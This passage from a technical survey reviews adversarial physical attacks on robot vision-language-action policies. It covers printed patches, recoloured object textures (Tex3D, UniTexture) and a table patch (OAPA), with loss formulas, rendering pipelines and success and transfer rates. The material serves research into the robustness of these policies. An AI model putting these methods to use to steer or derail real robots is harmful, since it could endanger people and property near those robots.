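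To simulate a patch that stays put in the workspace, *One Patch, Many Policies* gives each corner a position $X$ in the room and calculates where it appears in each camera's image:

$$x_v = \pi(P_v X), \qquad M_v(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[z_{\text{patch}}(x) \le z_{\text{scene}}(x) + \delta_z\big]$$

$P_v$ describes the position and lens of camera $v$, and $\pi$ divides by distance, which makes faraway things look smaller. The mask shows the patch at a pixel only if nothing in the scene is nearer to the camera, within a small tolerance $\delta_z$. So the patch changes shape and size in the image as the wrist moves, and the gripper can cover it.

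Pasting a patch into the camera image handles occlusion incorrectly. When the arm passes through the masked area, the program draws the patch over the arm. This hides part of the arm from the model, which a sheet lying on the table could never do, and leaves the patch fully visible when the arm should hide it. Both errors probably exaggerate the attack's effect. Wang and colleagues limited the problem by choosing positions that did not obscure objects or the robot, and Lu and colleagues chose positions that avoided the objects.

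### Ink, light and distance

Robot studies that separately measure the effects of ink, exposure, viewing angle and occlusion are hard to find. The drop from 100% failure in simulation to about 43% on a real robot can't be used to estimate the effect of printing the patch, because the tasks, robot, background and lighting also changed. A better comparison would use the same real robot for all trials, with a printed patch in half of them and a patch digitally pasted into the live camera image at the same spot in the other half.

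Ink is the first limit. The optimiser can choose any mixture of red, green and blue, but a printer cannot reproduce the most saturated screen colours, and black ink still reflects some light. Sharif and colleagues, who attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames, added a penalty for unprintable colours. In its usual form, for a patch with pixels $q$ and a set $C$ of printable colours, it is

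$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{q}\;\prod_{c\in C}\|q-c\|$$

The printability term in a patch's loss is zero for a pixel that exactly matches a printable colour and grows as the pixel gets further from all of them. The printable colours usually come from a standard palette rather than from measurements of the attacker's own printer, as *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) notes. UADA, UPA-RFAS and VLA-Hijack have no such term in their losses.

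*TRAP* (2026), which attacks the reasoning text that some VLAs write before acting, measures the colour change instead. The attacker prints a chart of known colours, photographs it in the workspace and trains a small network to predict how the camera will record each colour. The optimiser then uses the predicted colours. According to *TRAP*, a patch optimised only on a computer generally stops working once printed. Wang and colleagues still obtained 43% without calibration, but their patch only had to disrupt the robot. Making a model follow a chosen line of reasoning probably requires more accurate colours.

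*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) used this calibration in a small robot test. The robot was told to pick up a toy bee, while a printed patch on the wall was meant to make it pick up a watch instead. Without a patch, the robot picked up the bee in all 15 trials. It picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials with the paper's new attack, TRACO, and in 4 of 15 with a simpler attack on the actions. The difference between the two attacks could be due to chance. Picking up the watch is still stronger evidence that a patch works than simply failing to pick up the bee, because a plain sheet of paper might also cause a failure but would be unlikely to make the robot pick up the watch.

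TRACO repeatedly updates the desired actions for the positions the robot reaches when the current patch is present, much as Lee and colleagues did for their textured bottle. This kind of control has transferred poorly so far, with redirection succeeding in at most 12% of cases in tests between variants of another VLA, InstructVLA.

Colour calibration holds only for the lighting in which the attacker photographed the chart. If a lamp doubles the light on a patch and the camera's exposure stays the same, every area that was at least half as bright as the sensor's maximum turns white, and the differences between those areas disappear. A camera with automatic exposure may instead darken the whole image when a large white sheet enters the view, which would affect the policy even if the sheet were blank. *One Patch, Many Policies* varies brightness and contrast while optimising its patch but doesn't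 report how much this helps.

Distance and angle change how much of the image the patch covers. Lu and colleagues measured the effect of size with patches from real recordings on the separate OpenVLA-OFT models:

| Share of image covered | Average success |
|---|---|
| 3% | 79.8% |
| 5% | 61.5% |
| 7% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 20.8% |

A patch that covers 5% of the image at one metre covers 10% at 71 centimetres and 3% at 1.29 metres. The success rates in the table come from patches optimised separately for each size, so a print that merely looks smaller than planned would probably do less damage than those rates suggest. A patch on the wall can face the camera, as in the TRACO test, but one lying on the tabletop often appears at a shallow angle, which further shrinks its share of the image. Colouring the object itself, as Tex3D does, is one way to avoid this problem.

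A patch's apparent size changes much more when viewed from a wrist camera. Suppose the camera has a square image and a 90-degree field of view, and looks straight down at a 10-centimetre patch. The patch covers about 1.6% of the image from 40 centimetres up and 25% from 10 centimetres. If the hand then moves far enough sideways, the patch moves completely out of the image. Wang and colleagues optimised their patches with random rotation and shear, and Lu and colleagues used transformations that keep the patch's area constant. Neither method optimises a patch for a sixteenfold change in area during a single reach.

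## Tex3D and UniTexture: adversarial colours on the object itself

Tex3D, by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the Chen, Xue and Chen who attacked diffusion policies), attacks VLAs by recolouring an object without changing its shape. Colours on the target object mostly stay in view because the robot has to see an object to grasp it, whereas a patch on the table can slide out of the wrist camera's view as the hand moves towards the target. The recoloured object is as easy to hold as before, so any extra failures come from wrong actions.

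Chen and colleagues describe Tex3D as the first framework to optimise adversarial object textures end to end inside a VLA's simulation environment. The claim is narrow, since Lee and colleagues had published their textured bottle a month earlier, though their policy was not a VLA.

### Getting a gradient out of the simulator

To improve a texture, an attacker needs to know how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to each colour $c$ on the object. With $a$ for the policy's action and $O$ for the camera image, the chain rule gives

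$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial O}\,\frac{\partial O}{\partial c}$$

White-box access to the policy supplies the first two factors. The third describes how the image changes with the object's colours, so it has to come from the renderer. MuJoCo, the simulator that LIBERO runs on, draws images but doesn't calculate these derivatives.

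A differentiable renderer does calculate them. Chen and colleagues use one called nvdiffrast, but only for the object under attack:

1. MuJoCo simulates the scene and renders the background.
2. nvdiffrast draws the object with its current colours.
3. The program aligns the two renderers, using the same object pose and camera in both, so that the object appears in the right place at the right size.
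4. It adjusts the lighting in nvdiffrast to match MuJoCo's.
5. It combines the two images and gives the result to the policy.
6. It calculates the loss and follows the gradient back through the object's pixels to its colours.

The program uses a mask to combine the images, as the patch studies do, but the mask follows the object's outline. The background doesn't depend on $c$, so it needs no gradient. Geometric Red-Teaming had no gradient because the outcome of a rollout depends on contact between gripper and object. Tex3D avoids this problem by scoring the actions that the policy predicts for individual images.

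The full method made OpenVLA fail 88.1% of the time. The failure rate fell to 65.8% without the geometric alignment and to 76.8% without the lighting model. Alignment matters because if the two renderers place the object differently, a gradient meant for one part of the surface reaches another. Rendering the entire scene in nvdiffrast gave a failure rate of 84.6% and took about 24.8 seconds per optimisation step instead of 7.2.

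Combining two renderers could itself confuse a policy, so the group ran OpenVLA on combined images in which the object kept its ordinary colours. The policy's failure rate rose by at most 1.2 percentage points on any of the four LIBERO suites, far too little to explain the attack's effect.

### Colours at the corners of the mesh

Tex3D sets one colour at each vertex of the object's mesh. At a point inside a triangle, the renderer mixes the colours of the three corners:

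$$c(p) = \beta_1 c_1 + \beta_2 c_2 + \beta_3 c_3, \qquad \beta_1+\beta_2+\beta_3 = 1$$

The weights $\beta_i$ depend on how close the point is to each corner, so the colours change smoothly across each triangle and can't contain detail finer than the triangles. An ordinary texture is an image wrapped around the object, and an optimiser can fill it with fine detail that works only from the viewpoints used in training.

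Replacing the vertex colours with an ordinary texture weakened the attack, especially against the newer model, π0.5 (the successor of π0). The average failure rate over the four suites fell from 88.1% to 82.9% for OpenVLA and from 69.3% to 58.3% for π0.5.

### Giving the grasp more weight

An error matters more in some frames of a rollout than in others. If the hand is a centimetre off while crossing the table, the policy can still correct it, but the same error as the fingers close may make the robot miss the object.

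Tex3D therefore gives each frame $t$ a weight $w_t$, guided by the dynamics of the robot's movement. In outline, the untargeted attack maximises a weighted sum:

$$\max_c\; \sum_t w_t\; \mathbb{E}_{g\sim T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(g(O_t(c)),\,\ell)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the policy, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $g$ is a random transformation, as in EOT. The transformations vary the object's pose, the viewpoint and distance, and the image's brightness, contrast and blur.

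In one example from Chen and colleagues, the weight is 0.20 near the start, rises to 0.37 as the hand reaches for the object, and peaks at 0.90 at the grasp, about halfway through. It then falls to 0.32 while the robot carries the object and returns to 0.20 when the robot puts it down. An increase in the loss at the grasp therefore counts four and a half times as much as one at the start. With equal weights for all frames, OpenVLA's failure rate was 82.1%, six points lower than with Chen and colleagues' weighting. With random weights, it was 73.7%.

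A texture optimised on a single frame causes much of the damage without any of this, making OpenVLA fail in 69.0% of rollouts and π0.5 in 45.4%.

### Failure rates on four models

Chen and colleagues tested four VLAs on each LIBERO task 50 times, using each model's own gradients to optimise the textures against it. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four suites, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

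| Model | Ordinary colours | Random noise on the object | Tex3D, untargeted | Tex3D, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

The newer models fail much less often under normal conditions, but Tex3D made them fail in about seven out of ten rollouts. Random noise raised the failure rate by 2 to 7 points, so the optimisation accounts for most of the effect.

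The group also painted the objects plain green, red, yellow or blue. Depending on the colour and the suite, this raised the failure rate by 1.6 to 8.8 points for OpenVLA and 0.8 to 5.1 points for OpenVLA-OFT, so an unfamiliar colour alone is a minor problem for these models.

The targeted results are harder to interpret. The average distance between the attacked action and the attacker's target was 0.018 for OpenVLA and 0.037 for π0.5. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence of close control. Their evaluation followed Wang and colleagues' flat-patch study, which used a target of 0. If Tex3D used the same target, a policy that barely moved along the attacked axis would have been close to it without any attack. Measuring the same distance for an object in ordinary colours would show how much the texture contributed.

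### Transfer between model families

The next table averages the transfer results over the four suites. The last column subtracts the victim's failure rate with ordinary colours.

| Optimised on | Tested on | Failure rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 66.7% | 62 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA | 73.7% | 50 points |
| π0 | π0.5 | 54.8% | 52 points |
| π0.5 | π0 | 60.6% | 56 points |
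| OpenVLA | π0 | 39.7% | 35 points |
| OpenVLA | π0.5 | 32.1% | 29 points |
| π0 | OpenVLA | 52.5% | 28 points |
| π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | 42.7% | 38 points |

Within a model family, a texture made for another model raised the failure rate nearly as much as one made for the victim model. Between families, the increase fell to 28 to 38 points, still far more than the six points by which the UPA-RFAS patches lowered π0's success. However, the two studies differ in more than the attack surface, since Tex3D recoloured an object involved in the task, whereas the patches did not cover the objects.

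### Filters and other defences

Chen and colleagues tried four simple filters on OpenVLA's camera images: JPEG compression, added noise, median blur and fewer colour levels. The failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%. This is unsurprising, because such filters mainly remove fine detail and vertex colours form broad areas. A filter strong enough to remove them would probably also make objects such as a milk carton and a can of tomato sauce hard to tell apart.

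Training is more promising, and the group recommends more varied scenes in the training data and limits on implausible combinations of joint movements. But training against changes in colour carries a risk. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked VLAs with optimised spotlights and found that making a model robust to illumination can leave it unable to tell colours apart. Such a model might resist an adversarial texture but couldn't follow an instruction to pick up the red mug.

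### How visible the colours are

Chen and colleagues describe some of their perturbations as "nearly imperceptible". They tested four levels, three of which simply limit how far each colour value can change on a scale from 0 to 255:

| Level | Largest change per colour value | Share of the full range | Extra restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 64 | 25% | Penalty on the average squared difference |
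| L1 | 16 | 6% | None |
| L2 | 32 | 13% | None |
| L3 | 64 | 25% | None |

The description applies to L0 and L1. At L1, the colour of a mid-grey mug with a value of 128 can vary between 112 and 144. Someone might overlook this on an object that already has a printed label, but it would be easier to see on a plain white bowl.

For L0, the numbers don't justify the word by themselves. L0 allows the same maximum change as L3, so one part of the grey mug could have a value of 64 and another 192. The penalty discourages large changes overall, but it averages over the object, so changing 5% of the surface by the full 64 incurs the same penalty as changing the whole surface by about 14. A few conspicuous blotches could therefore produce only a small average change.

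The group also reports that Tex3D scores better than the flat patch on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. A brightly coloured square is easy to beat on that measure. Testing whether people would notice the texture would require showing it to them, ideally with an original and a recoloured object side by side and then one at a time.

Failure rates rose with the budget from L1 to L3, both on the attacked model and in transfer, and L0 was slightly weaker than the levels without the penalty. Chen and colleagues say that OpenVLA still failed more than 90% of the time on the Spatial suite "under strong attack", a phrase that doesn't identify a particular level. An attacker who prints a texture has another reason to choose a large budget, because a printer's colour errors could easily be as large as the changes allowed at L1.

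### Printed objects against printed patches

Printed textures had already fooled image classifiers from many angles. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023), researchers printed 20 objects and filmed each one by slowly circling it with a smartphone for about 20 seconds. The attack succeeded in 76 to 92% of the video frames, depending on the background and the model used to make the texture. Lee and colleagues later printed a textured cube and cylinder to test on their robot policy and ran 30 trials with each, combining five starting hand positions with six object poses. Both objects misled the robot, with a slight loss of effectiveness that the group attributes to lighting, shadows and print quality.

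Chen and colleagues first compared textures and patches in simulation. When nothing was moved, the flat patch was the stronger attack and caused failure every time. The failure rate it caused fell to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when the object was rotated. With Tex3D, the rate stayed between about 81% and 88% under changes in camera angle, object rotation and object position. The texture's advantage is therefore that it stays effective when the view changes. Part of this advantage probably comes from training, because Tex3D used EOT and the basic patch apparently did not.

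The robot test includes a patch trained with EOT, so it is the fairer comparison. The group used a Franka Panda arm with a single colour camera and 3D-printed both the ordinary objects and the adversarial versions. Printing both should keep weight and friction nearly the same. They ran 100 trials of each pick-and-place task and reported these ranges as the position varied:

| Attack on the real robot | Failure rate |
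|---|---|
| Flat patch | 40.8–50.8% |
| Flat patch trained with EOT | 49.8–56.6% |
| Tex3D | 66.8–67.6% |

These rates include failures that would have happened with ordinary colours. Subtracting the robot's normal failure rate would lower every figure by the same amount, leaving the gaps between the attacks unchanged. If that rate were 10%, the texture would account for about 57 percentage points and the EOT patch for 40 to 47.

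The gap between Tex3D and the EOT patch is 10 to 18 points. Each figure must be an average over several tasks, because a rate such as 66.8% can't come from a single set of 100 trials. All six figures are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit five tasks of 100 trials each. With 500 trials per figure, chance would not easily explain even the smallest gap, though it could explain a 10-point gap in 100 trials.

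Judging by the midpoint of each range, training the patch with EOT closed about a third of its gap to Tex3D. The rest of the gap may arise because the texture moves with the object or because it covers more of the camera image. Giving the patch and the texture the same visible area would separate these explanations. Testing objects printed in random colours would also help, since the comparison doesn't show how much unusual colouring of any kind disturbs this robot.

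### One texture for ten tasks

Tex3D optimises a separate texture for each task, but an attacker who repaints a bowl may not know what the robot's next instruction will be. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead optimises one texture for all ten tasks in a LIBERO suite. The paper's other criticism is that Tex3D attacks π models through a change in visual features, a proxy for the change in actions that the attacker wants.

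UniTexture looks for the texture $\theta$ that solves

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}}\big(F(\tilde I, L);\, a^*\big)\big]$$

The program samples a task $\tau$, then a frame $\xi$ from a demonstration of that task. It renders the object with the current texture, pastes it into the frame to make the image $\tilde I$, and gives $\tilde I$ and the instruction $L$ to the policy $F$. The loss measures how far the predicted action is from the attacker's target $a^*$. Sampling the tasks evenly keeps one easy task from determining the whole texture.

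As in Tex3D, the rendered object has to match its appearance in the simulator. Dai and colleagues fit the position and colour of the light for each camera, and the shininess and other material properties of each object. They then freeze these settings and optimise only the texture, an image wrapped around the mesh.

The loss depends on how the model produces actions. For OpenVLA, the attack reuses the targeted token loss that Wang and colleagues applied to flat patches. π0.5 uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a chunk of actions. At each moment, the network predicts the velocity of that change. The attack takes a normal chunk, replaces one coordinate with the target throughout to get $A^*$, and mixes the result with noise $\epsilon$:

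$$x_t = t\epsilon + (1-t)A^*, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[v_F(\tilde I, L, x_t, t)_{h,j} - (\epsilon - A^*)_{h,j}\Big]^2$$

Here $t$ is a time between 0 and 1, $H$ is the length of the chunk, $j$ is the attacked coordinate and $v_F$ is the predicted velocity. Minimising the loss trains the texture to steer the network towards the altered chunk. The program evaluates one value of $t$ at a time and never runs the full chain, much like the noise-estimate attack on diffusion policies.

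### Pushing the hand upwards

In the main experiments, the target was the largest possible upward movement. Dai and colleagues made separate textures for a plate and a bowl, objects that appear in every task of both suites they used, and updated each texture about 50,000 times. They then ran 100 rollouts per setting. At each step, they also computed the action the policy would have taken from the same position if the object had its normal colours. The last column gives the average difference between the two actions, as a percentage of the full upward command.

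| Model, suite and object | Success, unmodified image | Success, random colours | Success, UniTexture | Upward shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial, plate | 84% | 80% | 53% | 3.0 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial, bowl | 84% | 53% | 25% | −2.4 |
| OpenVLA, Goal, plate | 80% | 67% | 58% | 1.9 |
| OpenVLA, Goal, bowl | 80% | 62% | 29% | 2.5 |
| π0.5, Spatial, plate | 99% | 97% | 33% | 10.6 |
| π0.5, Spatial, bowl | 99% | 98% | 40% | 17.9 |
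| π0.5, Goal, plate | 97% | 97% | 77% | 6.6 |
| π0.5, Goal, bowl | 97% | 95% | 72% | 4.9 |

Optimised textures cut average success from 90.0% to 48.4%, while random colours lowered it to 81.1%. Nearly all of the drop from random colours came from OpenVLA. On OpenVLA's Goal plate, the optimised texture lowered success by only nine points more than random colours did, a difference that could be due to chance.

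Random colours hurt OpenVLA more here than in the Tex3D experiments, where they raised failure on the Spatial suite by nine points. This may be because Dai and colleagues replaced the whole texture with noise centred on mid-grey, so the bowl also lost its usual colour.

Steering worked on π0.5 but not on OpenVLA. The texture on the Spatial bowl did the most damage to OpenVLA and shifted its movements slightly downwards on average. The other OpenVLA shifts were close to those from random colours. Dai and colleagues attribute the failure to steer OpenVLA partly to its tokens, since a wrong token can disrupt the ones that follow, and partly to its sensitivity to any unfamiliar appearance. Their result also casts doubt on Tex3D's small target distances for OpenVLA, which would suggest it was the easiest of the four models to control.

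In one failed π0.5 rollout with the plate, the hand alternated between downward corrections and upward pushes. Without the attack, the average command for that task was downwards, at 12.4% of the maximum. The texture shifted the commands upwards by an average of 18.3%, enough to keep the hand from settling on its target.

The choice of direction made a large difference for π0.5 with the Spatial plate:

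| Direction of the target | Success | Shift in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 33% | 10.6 |
| Down | 91% | 2.7 |
| Away from the camera | 38% | 5.6 |
| Towards the camera | 62% | 4.8 |
| Right | 45% | 4.3 |
| Left | 68% | 3.8 |

A hand that drifts upwards can't reach the object, but a downward push often moves it the way the policy was about to move it anyway. On a real robot, even a small downward bias might press the gripper into the table, yet the downward texture would look like a harmless, failed attack if judged by success rates alone.

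### How universal the texture is

For π0.5 on the Spatial suite, each texture shifted the hand upwards and lowered success in all ten tasks. Two of the plate tasks failed in all ten rollouts. The optimisation used frames from all ten tasks, so these results don't test either texture on an unfamiliar instruction.

Textures made for one suite were also tested on the other. On the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 74% of the time with the Spatial texture on the plate and 81% with the one on the bowl, close to the 77% and 72% for textures made for Goal. On the Spatial suite, the Goal textures were much weaker than the Spatial ones, leaving success at 78% for the plate and 53% for the bowl instead of 33% and 40%. Every Spatial task requires putting a bowl on a plate, so both objects matter in every rollout. Goal tasks often require something else, and the plate may be little more than background.

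Textures transferred better from π0.5 to OpenVLA than in the other direction. Those made for π0.5 lowered OpenVLA's success rate to between 26% and 61%, while π0.5 still succeeded in 92 to 97% of rollouts with textures made for OpenVLA. In the Tex3D experiments, however, π0.5 failed in about 32% of rollouts with textures made for OpenVLA. Sharing one texture among ten tasks may weaken transfer, or the upward target may work less well on π0.5 when the gradients come from OpenVLA. Optimising one texture for a single task and another for ten tasks, with the same loss, would show which explanation is right.

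Dai and colleagues tested UniTexture only in simulation. The optimiser could choose any colour at every point, with no limit on how noticeable the texture was and no penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The lighting also stayed fixed at the simulator's settings. Tex3D did vary brightness and contrast during optimisation. With its textures, the failure rate was about 67% on the real robot, compared with 88% for OpenVLA in simulation.

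## A patch placed under the object: one pattern against five policies

An adversarial texture moves with the object, but the attacker has to design it for that object and repaint the object. *One Patch, Many Policies* uses a flat sheet that works under different objects. In its Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA), the attacker lays a 25-centimetre square on the table beneath the object they want the robot to mishandle. The object keeps its shape and colours, so any extra failures come from the robot's wrong actions.

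### One sheet seen by two cameras

The square has about the same area as a sheet of A4 paper. It is a grid of 50 by 50 coloured cells, each 5 millimetres wide, so an ordinary printer could reproduce the detail. During optimisation, the program puts the square under the first movable object that the instruction mentions, where that object sits in one reference layout of the task. The square stays there when the robot lifts the object.

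The program draws the square in perspective in the images from the fixed and wrist cameras, behind anything nearer to the camera, such as a mug or the gripper. It colours each visible pixel of the square by blending the colours of the nearest cells.

The square's outline and visible area don't depend on its colours, so the program can easily calculate how each cell affects each pixel. Both cameras contribute gradients to the same 2,500 cells, and the program varies the square's rotation, brightness and contrast as a form of EOT.

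In the tests, the simulator draws the square as part of the scene, so the pattern also has to work with a renderer that the optimisation didn't use. The gripper passes through the simulated square, whereas real paper could crumple or slide.

### Changing the values behind the action

The group optimised the patch on FastWAM, a world action model that learned to predict video during training but doesn't generate any while it controls the robot. FastWAM plans 32 actions at a time. Its action module holds 32 vectors, called hidden tokens, just before it converts its internal values into movements. The patch is designed to change these vectors as much as possible.

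The program runs FastWAM on the same scene with and without the patch, keeping the instruction, joint readings and starting noise the same. With $h$ for all the hidden values without the patch and $h_p$ for those with it, the group tried two measures of the change:

$$D_R = \frac{\|h_p-h\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad D_C = 1-\frac{h_p\cdot h}{\|h_p\|\,\|h\|}$$

Relative RMS distance, $D_R$, measures the whole change relative to the original values, while cosine distance, $D_C$, measures only the change in direction. If the patch doubled every value, $D_R$ would be 1 and $D_C$ would be 0. If it turned the vector of values by 60 degrees without changing its length, $D_R$ would still be 1, but $D_C$ would be 0.5.

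The attacker doesn't have to specify a wrong movement, so one patch can be optimised on ten tasks that require different movements. For small changes, the effect on the action is roughly $J(h_p-h)$, where $J$ describes how the final conversion responds to each hidden value. But neither distance includes $J$, so a patch could change the hidden values a lot and still leave the robot's movement almost the same.

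The group made one patch with each distance, using demonstrations from the Long suite and 8,000 updates. They then tested both patches on FastWAM and four other policies without optimising them further.

### How much damage any square would do

The control was a square of random colours in the same place. Each success rate below is an average over the four LIBERO suites and comes from 400 rollouts. The last column is the drop in success rate from the random square divided by the drop from the cosine patch.

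| Policy | No patch | Random square | RMS patch | Cosine patch | Share of loss also caused by random square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.5% | 53% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% | 11% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.25% | 38.75% | 21% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 50.0% | 19% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26.0% | 25% |

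The first three policies are world action models and the last two are VLAs. The attack on FastWAM was the second most successful in absolute terms, after the one on π0, but the random square alone caused about half the damage. On the other four policies, the optimised pattern accounted for at least three quarters of the damage. Transfer is the stronger result because the attacker never used the parameters or outputs of the policies the patch transferred to.

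These shares apply only to a square of random colours. The group did not test a blank sheet or an ordinary placemat, which might disturb the policies less. The two distance measures worked about equally well, with average success of 38.4% for RMS and 36.8% for cosine, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect varied much more between suites. Averaged over the five policies, the results were:

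| Suite | No patch | Random square | Cosine patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 92.4% | 61.4% | 11.4% |
| Object | 98.8% | 90.4% | 17.4% |
| Goal | 97.0% | 87.6% | 56.4% |
| Spatial | 97.6% | 84.0% | 62.0% |

The patch worked best on Long, which supplied its training images, and on Object. Like the Object tasks, some Long tasks involve putting groceries in a basket, which may explain why the patch transferred so well to Object. On Spatial, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of rollouts with the random square, 58% with the RMS patch and 49% with the cosine patch. With 100 rollouts each, these figures give no evidence that optimisation helped there. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on Spatial fell only from 88% with the random square to 80% with the cosine patch, which could also be due to chance.

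### The same patch elsewhere on the table

To test whether the position matters, the group moved the patches to three fixed places on the table. The success rates for the cosine patch were:

| Policy | Lower left | Centre | Lower right | Under the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 73.25% | 78.25% | 85.75% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 82.5% | 81.25% | 91.0% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 82.25% | 74.75% | 90.75% | 38.75% |
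| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.0% | 78.0% | 85.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 77.0% | 50.5% | 82.5% | 26.0% |

Moving the patch away from the object at least halved its effect on most policies. On FastWAM, a random square under the object did more damage than the optimised patch did in any of the other three places. Placement evidently mattered as much as the pattern for this policy.

The wrist camera is a likely explanation. Its field of view is 90 degrees, so the square covers about 10% of the image from 40 centimetres up and all of it from 12.5 centimetres, except where the object and fingers hide it. A patch under the target therefore takes up most of the view just before the robot grasps.

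But the program optimised the patches only for positions under objects, so they may work less well elsewhere. Optimising a new patch for the centre of the table would show how much of the difference comes from this. The group also tested the random square only under the objects, so the results don't show whether the optimised patterns had more effect than a random one at the other places.

### Choosing which object the robot mishandles

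Six of the Long tasks require the robot to move two objects. For these, the group put the patch under the second object instead of the first and ran 60 rollouts per policy with each patch. The five policies together completed 10 of 300 rollouts (3.3%) with the RMS patch and 7 of 300 (2.3%) with the cosine patch.

The robot still handled the first object correctly in 253 of the 290 failures (87%) with the RMS patch and 265 of the 293 (90%) with the cosine patch. Including successful rollouts, it handled the first object correctly 272 times with the cosine patch, but finished the second in only 7 of those. Videos also showed that most failures happened while the robot was handling the second object. π0's failures were less concentrated on the second object, since it completed the first in only 63 to 69% of them.

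This is good evidence that the disruption is localised. The patch is much larger than a typical tabletop object, so the fixed camera would usually have seen part of it while the robot was moving the first object. This rarely caused a failure, and the robot mostly failed once it had to work above the patch.

The evidence that an attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles is weaker, because the patch was under the second object, which also comes later in the task. An attack that gradually pushed the robot off course could make it mishandle only the second object wherever the patch lay. The missing comparison is to place the patch under the first object and count how often the robot still moves the second one correctly. Testing a random square under the second object would show whether the choice of target depends on the optimised pattern.

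Even if both tests came out in the attacker's favour, the attacker would be targeting a place rather than a particular object. The patch stays on the table, so the attacker has to know where the object will be, and another object put there might be affected instead. The attacker also doesn't choose how the robot fails. It might miss the object, drop it or push it over.

### TAPDreamer: a fixed patch in the camera image

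Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, published an earlier patch attack on world action models. (This is a different Lu from the one behind UPA-RFAS.) Their method uses only the model's image encoder, which is often public, and six images from demonstrations of one task. With $E$ for the encoder, $x_j$ for an image and $T_p(x_j)$ for the same image with patch $p$, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{6N}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\|E(T_p(x_j))-E(x_j)\|_1$$

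where $N$ is the number of values in the encoder's output. The attacker needs no actions, simulator or access to the part of the model that controls the robot.

The program pastes the patch into the top-left corner of the external camera's image, where it covers 13% of that image, or 6.5% of the two camera images together. On LIBERO, the patch reduced FastWAM's success rate from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch reduced it to 81.45%. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the success rate fell from 90.86% to zero, and to 79.2% with a random patch. The patches also transferred to two versions of DreamWAM, whose success rates fell to 1.0% and 1.45%, and to Motus, whose success rate fell to 10.6%.

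A small patch can have such a large effect because the encoder contains an attention layer, which lets each part of the image influence distant parts. Before this layer, less than 1% of the change caused by the patch lay outside the patch's area. After it, 71% did, compared with less than 1% for a random patch. The change was nearly the same in every scene. When Lu and colleagues restored the layer's normal attention weights but left the patch in place, only about a third of the change in the robot's actions remained.

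In FastWAM, this shift pushed the hand downwards, suppressed lifting and made the gripper more likely to open. Much of the effect amounted to mixing the correct hand movement with the same fixed movement in every scene. After the patch was gone, the gripper commands began to recover at the next replanning step, but objects the robot had already dropped stayed dropped.

These results depended on the patch's exact position. When the group moved the same patch to any other corner of the image, FastWAM succeeded in 93.5 to 95% of rollouts. Optimising a new patch for each corner reduced success to zero again. With random patches in those corners, FastWAM succeeded in 94 to 98% of rollouts, so the 81% success rate with a random patch in the top-left corner partly reflects what the patch covered there. A random-patch control is useful only if it is in the same place as the optimised patch.

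Size mattered almost as sharply. A patch covering 3.35% of the input left FastWAM at 65.6%, whereas one covering 3.96% left it at 3.85%.

### OAPA against other patches

*One Patch, Many Policies* compares OAPA with TAPDreamer, UPA-RFAS and two other attacks. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0 and π0.5 with a small patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's image. Their loss targets only the first of the ten denoising steps. In their own tests, this made π0 fail in 99.8% of tasks, while attacking the first three steps together made it fail in 77.5%. They attribute the difference to gradients from different steps partly cancelling.

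*PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) targets the visual information that FastWAM's action module reads. It briefly tests all 30 layers, then optimises a patch against those where the patch most increases what the action module takes in. Attacking three layers chosen this way reduced success on the Long suite to 1.5%, compared with 47.5% for the three layers whose values changed most. A large internal change therefore doesn't guarantee failure, which supports OAPA's decision to attack the last values before the action.

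In OAPA's comparison, every patch was optimised on FastWAM and placed under the object, with the same size and training data. The last column covers the switching test.

| Patch | Success on FastWAM | Average on the other four policies | Success with patch under second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random square | 62.25% | 85.5% | – |
| TAPDreamer | 41.5% | 82.4% | 47.3% |
| PASA-KV | 36.0% | 76.6% | 42.3% |
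| UPA-RFAS | 48.75% | 67.7% | 30.0% |
| DRIFT | 40.75% | 47.8% | 11.0% |
| OAPA, RMS | 35.25% | 39.1% | 3.3% |
| OAPA, cosine | 32.5% | 37.9% | 2.3% |

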